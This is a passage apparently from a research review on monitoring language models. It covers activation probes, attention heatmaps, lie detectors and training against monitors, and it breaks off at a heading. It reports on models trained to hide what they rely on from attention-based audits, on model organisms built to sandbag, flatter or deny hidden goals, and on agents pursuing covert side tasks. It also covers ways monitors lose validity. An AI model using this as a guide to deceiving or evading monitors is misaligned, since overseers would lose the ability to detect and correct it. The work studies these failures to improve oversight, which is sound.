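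In Oldfield and colleagues' main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and answers A or B to say whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The researchers also ran each case without the hint, so they knew when the hint had changed the answer. They kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to work out whether the model would have given that answer without the hint.

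These monitors are more powerful than linear probes. Each is a small set of trained parameters that is attached to the language model and becomes active only after the model has answered. It can use the stored results from every layer, so a poor score is unlikely to come from choosing the wrong layer.

Oldfield and colleagues altered the transcript by paraphrasing the anecdote, packing the original words into a single message, or adding a system prompt that introduced the conversation as a replay. They trained and tested a separate monitor on each version, always to predict the original behaviour. For comparison, they also used the answer margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the two answers in the original run.

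| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System prompt added | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin alone | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations scored 0.004 to 0.014 higher than the best substitute, and for the smaller Gemma model the interval for that difference included zero. In a second task, an agent reviewed proposed changes to a program after someone had planted an instruction to accept them. The original activations again scored slightly higher than every substitute. On Gemma-4-12B, however, the answer margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference too small to be conclusive.

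Paraphrasing caused a much larger drop, between 0.067 and 0.102 on the forum task, because a model's answer can depend on the exact words. For some anecdotes, the paraphrase changed whether the hint had an effect. In those cases, the original activations often performed much better than the alternatives, while the AUROC of the answer margin fell by as much as 0.275. The original run seems to matter most when the model was close to giving a different answer.

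A high score on live activations is therefore weak evidence that the monitor has detected something available only in the live run. This is convenient for a developer who stores transcripts, because the model can process them again later and a monitor can read the resulting activations, though this takes extra computation. The experiment does not show that a text classifier requiring little computation would do as well, since every substitute for the live activations still came from the same large model. Asking the model whether the hint had changed its answer gave an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.80.

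### How much readings vary by themselves

To judge whether two sets of attention weights are surprisingly different, researchers need to know how much such weights usually vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters, and compared their attention weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The weights varied little between seeds on single sentences from film reviews, but widely on the notes of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search had found on those notes were therefore less surprising.

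Heatmaps from models trained with different seeds can disagree and still be faithful, because the models may reach the same answer in different ways and each heatmap may accurately describe its own model. Probes are a simpler case because the language model stays fixed and only the probe changes. A logistic probe with a penalty on its weights has a single best solution for a given training set, so the seed should matter little if training converges. Probes with several layers are not guaranteed to have a single best solution.

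Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design for detecting cyberattack requests with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. They measured a weighted error over nine test sets, penalising false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Using the chosen seed instead of a typical one reduced the error by a median of 0.003 across designs. The difference between designs was more than ten times as large. With typical seeds, the basic linear probe had an error of 0.064 and the best design had 0.025.

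Kramár and colleagues then resampled the results to estimate how often one design would beat another if they could choose from 100 seeds for each. Their preferred design beat the basic linear probe every time. It beat a design found by Google's automated search system, AlphaEvolve, 51% of the time, so there was no real difference between those two. Training each of them once would still have produced an apparent winner. The researchers also found that the seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the one they had chosen, so choosing a seed by its test error overstates how good the probe is.

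Even a finished probe can give different readings on the same text, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of operations. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100 both times, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors change the order of their additions with the batch size (the number of inputs they handle together), which changes constantly in a busy service.

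*Same Probe, Different Numbers* measures the effect on 768 probes for sentiment and spam, across three language models, three batch sizes and three numerical formats. The table shows how often a probe's classification changed between two runs on the same input, with separate figures for pairs of runs that generated the same tokens and pairs that generated different ones.

| Position the probe reads | All cases | Same tokens | Different tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
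|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Rounding alone almost never changed a verdict, but it occasionally changed a token the model generated, and from then on the probe was applied to a different text. With bfloat16, a common format that stores few digits, changing the batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the runs had different tokens. With the more precise float32 format, changing the batch size changed no tokens or verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

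Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they go both ways. At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved the other way. A monitor that blocks requests could therefore pass a request on one occasion and block the same request on another, while its published accuracy stays the same. Sentiment and spam are also easy tasks, and probes that work close to their threshold should be more sensitive. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained each probe only once, so it has no seed baseline to compare with these figures.

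Rounding also produces a small exception to the information ceiling. The proof assumes that the text determines the activations, but in the 2.1% of cases just mentioned, the same prompt led to different first tokens. In those cases, a run's activations could show which token was coming when the text alone could not. The ceiling holds again if $O$ includes the batch and the hardware.

### Success by memorising

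A probe can also score well because it has learned the task with little help from the representations it reads. A linear probe reading activations of 4,000 numbers can nearly always separate 4,000 training texts perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on at most 800 texts. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the representations helped, so developers test probes on held-out texts.

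John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that testing a probe on held-out texts does not always rule out memorisation. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For comparison, they designed control tasks that give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Cat", for example, might always be class 7. No model could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Because the same words recur in the held-out texts, memorising works there too.

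Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, and much of its accuracy may come from memorising words. Another probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points and gives better evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo were not selective. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were much more selective, so which layer appears to represent parts of speech better depends on the measure.

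A monitor classifies whole texts, which seldom recur, so a probe trained on random labels for individual texts could only guess the labels of new ones. The labels have to depend on something that does recur, such as a prompt's topic, template or source. A developer could train the same kind of probe to separate two collections of harmless prompts. If it does so as accurately as the original probe separated harmful from harmless prompts, the original accuracy may reflect only a difference between sources.

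A failed monitor needs the opposite kind of control, one that checks whether it could read the activations at all. Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to a model's activations in some cases and subtracted it in others, at random. Their monitors learned to tell the two apart. Since nothing in the text indicated which was which, they could have done so only by reading the model's internal state.

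## Models trained to show misleading attention

Pruthi and colleagues point out that no model produced the heatmaps Jain and Wallace found by searching, so those heatmaps could not have misled an auditor.

Training a whole model to show different attention weights is a stronger test than substituting the weights directly. It answers the objection to substituted weights because one set of parameters has to produce the new weights for every text, including texts outside the training data, and the other layers adapt to them. If such a model predicts well, an auditor might see its heatmaps in practice.

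### An adversary with one set of parameters

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models of this kind on four of Jain and Wallace's tasks. They started from an ordinary classifier and trained a second one, the adversary, to make the same predictions with attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

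where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the original. The first term is the total variation distance between the two predictions. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows when the adversary puts weight where the original put little. The correct labels do not appear in the formula, so the adversary learned the task only by copying the original. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in attention is worth compared with a difference in prediction.

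The table shows what happened as Wiegreffe and Pinter raised $\lambda$. "Divergence" in it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69.

| $\lambda$ | Film reviews, F1 | Film reviews, divergence | Diabetes notes, F1 | Diabetes notes, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.043 | 0.779 | 0.098 |
| 0.0002 | 0.906 | 0.059 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
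| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.691 | 0.645 | 0.693 |

On film reviews, attention could change almost as much as the divergence measure allows with a drop of about 0.02 in F1. On the diabetes notes, a divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the 0.706 that a BiLSTM reaches with uniform weights. In their search, Jain and Wallace had also struggled with the notes of patients who have diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they add that the earlier search for alternative attention weights made manipulation look much easier than it is, because it moved attention further than their trained adversary did for the same change in prediction. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversary still gave several words more than a tenth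 of the weight each.

For each task, they also selected the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average divergence above 0.4. They then used adversarial weights to guide the word-level model from their earlier control.

| Task | Original, F1 | Best adversary, F1 | Word-level model guided by the original | Word-level model guided by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
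| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The adversaries in the third column scored almost as well as the original models, though Wiegreffe and Pinter chose them by their scores on the test data, which slightly inflates those scores. The last column comes from different adversaries, all trained with $\lambda$ at 0.001. On the diabetes notes, that adversary was a worse classifier than the original, which may partly explain why its weights were a poor guide for the word-level model. That explanation doesn't apply to the film reviews, where the adversary scored 0.905 but the word-level model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights.

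The exception is the anaemia notes, where the adversary's weights guided the word-level model as well as the original's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of these notes are positive, and that positive notes tend to contain a few telling words that an adversary cannot easily shift attention away from. At this setting, the adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original's than on the other tasks.

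"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that adversarial training cannot easily fake what ordinary attention learns about the words. The guide scores support this, but an auditor usually has only one model, with no ordinarily trained version to compare it with. A guide score below the uniform baseline would be a warning sign, and it would have exposed the adversarial models on both film-review datasets. It would have missed the one on the diabetes notes, which scored 0.099 above the baseline.

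Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the training on seven classification datasets. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the ordinary models, while the divergence ranged from 0.19 for tweets about drug reactions to 0.66 for AG News. They also tried question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training did not produce different attention in those tasks. They report this failure in one sentence, without figures or settings. Attention may be harder to change in those tasks, or the training may have needed more adjustment.

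The same researchers estimated how much the hidden state with the highest weight reveals about the model's output, then the state with the second highest weight, and so on. In their ordinary BiLSTM models, states with more weight were also more informative, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. In the adversaries the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that attention is robust. But the correlation could also stay high because many hidden states in a BiLSTM carry the evidence, so an adversary can shift its weight from one informative state to another, which may be at the position of a word like "was". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis links the output to the hidden states, not to the words.

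### Hiding the words a model needs

Someone defending a biased classifier would only need to keep its attention off the few words that would reveal the bias. Pruthi and colleagues studied this kind of manipulation. They chose tasks in which certain words are known to be needed for high accuracy, so they could tell whether a model relied on those words without consulting its attention weights.

One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender an even stronger clue. An ordinary BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy, but only 93.3% when the biographies had no gender words. In another task, they labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female using only the pronouns. In a third, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to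 each sentence from a film review, so that only the review's words indicated whether it was positive. The last task was to predict from a reference letter whether a university had admitted the student, and the key words were the student's rank and percentile at the end of the letter.

They then trained models to do each task while keeping attention off the key words. The table gives the results for the BiLSTM. "Attention" is the average share of attention weight on the key words.

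| Task | Accuracy without the key words | Ordinary model, accuracy | Ordinary model, attention | Manipulated model, accuracy | Manipulated model, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender of a biography | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | almost 0% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
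| Reference letters | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 76.9% | 3.9% |

The first two rows give the strongest evidence that attention weights can hide which words a model uses. The manipulated occupation classifier put almost no attention on "she" or "Mr.", yet it was as accurate as before and about three points more accurate than a model without access to those words. The evidence is even stronger for the biographies labelled by pronoun, because the BiLSTM was right only 63.3% of the time without pronouns.

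The BiLSTM results on the other two tasks are weaker. On film reviews, the model lost more than half of the accuracy that the key words had added. On the letters, its attention to the ranks barely changed. A more forceful version of the training lowered accuracy to 74.2%, no better than without the ranks, so that model may have stopped using them. BERT's attention was more effective at hiding its reliance on the key words and the ranks. On the reviews, BERT kept about 91% accuracy with less than 0.01% of its average attention on the key words.

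Pruthi and colleagues also tested tasks other than classification, which had been the main focus of earlier studies. To reverse a sequence, a network has to copy each output symbol from one known input position, and an ordinary network put 94.1% of its attention on that position. A manipulated network put 0.01% there and still got 99.8% of the symbols right, compared with 88.1% for a network with uniform attention. In English-to-German translation, manipulation reduced the share of attention on the matching source word from 20.6% to 7.0%, and BLEU from 24.4 to 23.7. Wen and colleagues' failure with question answering therefore doesn't justify a general trust in heatmaps outside classification.

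The information about gender had reached the output through neighbouring hidden states. In a BiLSTM, the hidden states of the words around "she" can carry a trace of it, so the model can use the pronoun while attending only to words an auditor would not object to. Pruthi and colleagues tested this by setting the attention weights on all pronouns to zero in a trained model for the pronoun task. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which has no encoder and so cannot pass information between positions, fell to about 50%. Its pronoun vectors had grown much longer during training, which made up for their tiny attention weights.

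How the networks produced misleading attention also varied with the random seed. Among the networks manipulated on copying and reversing tasks, some had heatmaps that were off by one or two positions, while others put all their attention on the first hidden state. An auditor who had learned to interpret one of these misleading heatmaps could not assume that the next model worked the same way.

Zeroing the attention weights on pronouns is an ablation, and on its own it would have suggested that the BiLSTM did not need pronouns. Changing the input is a safer test, because if an auditor replaces "she" with "he" throughout a biography and the prediction changes, the model is sensitive to gender, whichever hidden state carried the information.

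### What people concluded from the heatmaps

To test whether manipulated attention would deceive people, Pruthi and colleagues recruited three graduate students who were unfamiliar with the project. Each student looked at 50 predictions from each of three BiLSTM occupation classifiers, with the words shaded by attention, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions, but for none from the classifier trained to keep attention off gender words, although it also relied on gender. They also answered yes for none of the predictions from the third classifier, an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's.

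The students then rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary classifier scored 3.00, the manipulated one 2.67 and the adversary 1.00. The adversary had usually concentrated its weight on a single uninformative word, and people could see that something was wrong. The manipulated classifier kept its weight on words such as "medicine", which do help to identify a physician. Its heatmap was plausible because most of the highlighted words were reasonable evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test might not have caught the manipulation for the same reason, since Pruthi and colleagues' simplest word-level model reached 93.8% without any gender words.

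Three students are a very small sample, and they may have agreed almost perfectly because they all followed the same rule and looked for shading on a gender word. Their answer "no" meant only that they had "no reason to suspect" an influence, which is weaker than believing there was none. They gave that answer even for the adversary whose highlights they distrusted. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, ran a larger experiment with 200 participants, using a different explanation method, GradCAM. They altered the explanations of text classifiers directly instead of training a model to produce misleading ones, and found that these could also fool people. They also trained detectors that recognised even slight alterations with more than 80% accuracy, provided the detectors had enough knowledge of the subject matter.

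### When training rewards a reading

Pruthi and colleagues argue that even if ordinary attention weights offer some insight, that insight "would rely on knowing the objective on which models were trained". This holds however the dispute over ordinary attention is resolved. Ordinary training does not reward any particular heatmap, so although the weights may mislead, nothing pushes them to mislead in a particular direction. A researcher who finds that they track gender bias in ten ordinary classifiers therefore has some reason to trust them in an eleventh. But if the eleventh was trained to show a particular pattern, the first ten are no evidence about it. An auditor cannot tell from the heatmap which case applies, and so needs to know how the model was trained.

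Training a model against a probe can likewise break the link between the probe's score and the behaviour it was built to detect. A developer who relies on an activation monitor therefore has reason to keep its scores out of training and to reserve some probes for testing.

In an example with invented numbers from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025), a developer has many ideas for training a model with the right goals, and one in ten works. A test passes 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones. Among 100 models trained on ideas picked at random, 9 of the 10 good ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

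If the developer instead builds the test into training, and a bad model needs only a slight change to pass it, nearly all the models pass and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. The first figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the second is a judgement, as MacDermott says, because nobody can be sure which path training would take.

Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so a developer who holds the test back has to train five or six on average to get one that passes, and training a large model is expensive. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the cost of retraining depends partly on what a developer leaves out of training, and that some measures are better held in reserve and others better used. Holding the test back also helps less when the test is weak. If one model in 100 is good and good models are only twice as likely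 to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 1% to 2%. A commenter on MacDermott's post adds that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, so discarding one model and trying another idea gains less than the example suggests.

The two uses are also harder to separate in practice, because developers change things in response to test results. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an arrangement meant to limit this. Its outermost monitors and audits serve as a "test set", which it neither trains against nor consults while developing a fix. When they reveal a problem, its researchers build a separate, simple evaluation that recreates it, and use that evaluation to develop the fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors still influence training indirectly, since it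 acts on what they find.

The same report shows that a policy of keeping training separate from monitoring can fail by accident. Anthropic says that it does not train against monitors that read a model's activations or its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It lists two exceptions, both involving the written reasoning. Some of the training data had been screened by filters that could read the reasoning. A technical error also let the code that computes rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its attempts at tasks. The error affected two earlier models as well, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way the final model reasons.

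In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident. It argues that a safety assessment loses its value if outsiders cannot be confident that development went as planned. It also notes that Anthropic's own case for the model's safety did not rely much on the written reasoning.

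A simple audit would probably have found the larger error. Redwood Research suggests reading exactly what the reward code receives in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that none of the 100 shows the fault is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests a counterfactual check that changes only the written reasoning and tests whether the reward changes, which a computer can run on any number of episodes. A developer could check a probe the same way, by altering its recorded scores and confirming that no reward changes and that no training example enters or leaves the data.

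Not everyone thinks the separation should be permanent. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues for research into training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). He says that all training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, and that whether internals are a worse proxy than behaviour is an empirical question. Internals might also help to specify things that are hard to judge from outside, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He thinks the strongest objection is that interpretability should be kept out of training so that it can serve as a test set, but he doubts that the tools are good enough for that yet and says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

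In February 2026, Nanda said he did not know whether a new probe would still work on a model trained against an old one. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gave a first answer in September, from experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In some runs, a fixed probe's scores improved while the model kept complying with harmful requests. In other runs, behaviour improved, and new probes fitted to those models detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values before training. The paper reports that new probes could also detect harmfulness where the fixed probe had failed.

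This is good evidence that a monitor can fail after training even when the property is still decodable. It is more limited evidence about how monitors would perform in use, because the main scores come from held-out examples of the same kind as those used to fit the probes. The paper leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

A developer should therefore validate a monitor again after each training run, even if, as far as anyone knows, its scores played no part in the training. If a newly fitted probe separates harmful from harmless cases and the old one does not, the information is still in the activations but the old probe no longer detects it. If neither probe flags anything, the behaviour may have disappeared or the probes may be missing it, and only a separate test of the behaviour can tell which. The labels used to fit and test the probes must not come from the old probe, or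 the new one will learn its mistakes.

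## Tests on models whose beliefs are known

Scoring a detector requires knowing the right answer for each test case, and researchers studying attention rarely knew it. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which are only another estimate of importance, so when the two disagreed, the comparison couldn't show which was wrong. Pruthi and colleagues did know the right answer, because they chose tasks that a model cannot do well without using certain words.

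The problem is harder for lie detection. On a common definition, a model lies when it says something false while believing it to be false. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, it may now believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to answer "green" as a reflex with no belief behind it. A detector that does not flag the answer has failed only in the first case, but the output is the same in all three, so it doesn't show whether the detector failed.

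Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute found signs that existing benchmarks mislabel some answers as lies. One benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a question about a hazardous subject correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly when the setting suggests harm. The researchers had a language model recheck Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the checker's labels differed from the benchmark's on 34% of the supposed lies. If the checker's labels are right, a perfect lie detector would leave about a third of the supposed lies unflagged, and the benchmark would count each one as a miss.

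### Building liars with a known belief

Researchers usually test detectors of hidden deception on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the builders had checked only behaviour, such as whether a model did worse on a test unless the prompt contained a password. The builders of one of these families wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

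In the best-supported family, each model was trained to assume either a male or a female user and to deny knowing the user's gender. Even in this family, an earlier version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time on new questions where gender mattered.

Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about its own behaviour are unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, the ordinary version of the model answered that it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

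Cooney and colleagues therefore made their own organisms from the two Qwen models, which have 27 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of the seven hidden behaviours are assumptions about the user's gender, and a third is underperforming on mathematics questions in English. The other four are inventing citations on AI safety, self-promotion, steering users away from harming animals, and flattering people who seem to work at Anthropic. One of the 14 combinations of model and behaviour did not lie consistently, which left 13.

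To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked. The model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, mixed with ordinary trivia, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the transcripts, including the reasoning. The resulting model reasons openly about its secret but denies it in the answer. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one organism reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "contente". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows, then answers that it has no such information.

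Cooney and colleagues used the models' written reasoning as evidence of belief, keeping only responses that clearly showed it. But the models had been trained on such reasoning and might have been reciting it, so the researchers wrote new questions that made the hidden belief relevant without asking about it, such as translations in which the grammar depends on the user's gender. The gender organisms built on the older Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including disguised ones. These tests covered three of the seven behaviours, so the written reasoning is the only evidence for the other four.

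Such tests also involve a circularity, which the researchers acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way to detect the lie, so the tests can include only lies that somebody already knows how to catch in some setting.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built a test in which models lie because a prompt tells or pressures them to. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each again under one of 128 prompts, of which 64 encourage honesty and 64 induce lying. Half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. Labeling an answer as a lie is less certain when the prompt assigns a role, because Ghosh found that a role can shift a truth probe's readings along with the answers.

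The study compared four detectors. A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and the answer without the system prompt and rated its confidence that the model was lying. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that published it, was trained on true and false statements completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and it averaged its score over the tokens of an answer. The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new, read the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when the model was asked whether it had lied in its last message. The last detector used no activations. After the suspect answer, the model was asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector classified the pattern of log-probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

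On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across 31 models with public weights, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of model ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But the trend is loose enough that the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model, and 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. Part of the judge's improvement comes from having reasoning to read. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which don't write out separate reasoning.

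These scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the median scores on prompted lies with those on the trained organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
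| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, well ahead of the rest. But the researchers had discarded responses whose reasoning did not reveal the belief, which gave a judge that reads reasoning an advantage. No one had told or trained the models to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, either.

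The two probes have the same AUROC on the trained organisms but very different balanced accuracies. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it usually scored lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that it flagged the two at nearly the same rate, possibly because nearly all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the threshold for this design, its detection rate on role-played deception fell from the published 96% to 73.2%.

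To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts that had produced the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still performed at chance, so these detectors failed on this kind of secret even when a prompt created it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's drop.

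Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is plausible and the strong one is far out of reach of current methods. A signal that correlates with misbehaviour is enough for the weak hope.

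### More data and larger probes

Four months later, the research organisation FAR.AI published much better results, some of them on the same organisms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train the probes in *Telling FIBS* to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They leave aside intent and true but misleading statements. They separate contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective ones, which can be identified only by knowing something about the model. For example, a denial of having a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

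Contextual falsehoods are easy to label, and the labels apply to any competent model. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half containing a falsehood, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. A reply of "no" is false if the first answer was honest and true if it was deceptive, so a probe cannot do well just by recognising dishonest conversations.

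The probes read six layers of the model. The simplest are linear probes, one per layer, whose scores are averaged. The most elaborate, which the researchers call axial, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and across layers. Another, called EFC, summarises how the activations vary together over the tokens it reads. To score an agent's action, the researchers append a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, and fill in the reply themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". They use the difference:

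$$\text{score} = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes})$$

Here $f$ is the probe's estimate that the reply is false. Anything in the conversation that raises both estimates equally cancels out.

They tested this on two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which some agents are told to pursue a hidden side task. The probes had to pick out the steps agents took after starting the side task. The best reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but cost far more to run. The gap was wider when few false alarms were allowed. On the largest Qwen model, with each detector's threshold set on the test data to give 1% false alarms, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

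Probe performance on SHADE-Arena kept rising with the amount of training data, up to the full set, and also rose with model size. All probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family. On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98 and the linear probes scored 0.89.

The probes also detected many introspective falsehoods, although none of the falsehoods in their training data required knowledge of a particular model. In one test, the researchers kept general-knowledge questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it change its answer. The axial probe separated the changed answers from the honest ones almost perfectly on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, and so did the simple baseline of comparing the log-probabilities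 the model gives to admitting and denying.

For hidden goals, they used the seven behaviours from Cooney and colleagues on the newer Qwen model and added an eighth organism of their own. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight and a little above 0.8 on the two gender organisms. Its median was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 reached using the model's own log-probabilities. A model can deny its goal every time and still assign slightly lower probability to the reply when the denial is false. On these organisms, that small difference was as informative as the activations.

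The probe did poorly only on the mathematics organism, where its AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right and that this model may not believe it underperforms when someone simply asks. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, since a model could have the belief while doing mathematics and lack it when discussing itself. But this is the behaviour for which Cooney and colleagues had the strongest evidence of belief, and the denials in the test had passed a check of the model's reasoning. If a low score can count as evidence that the model lacks the belief, the test can no longer show that the detector has failed.

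### Why the results differ

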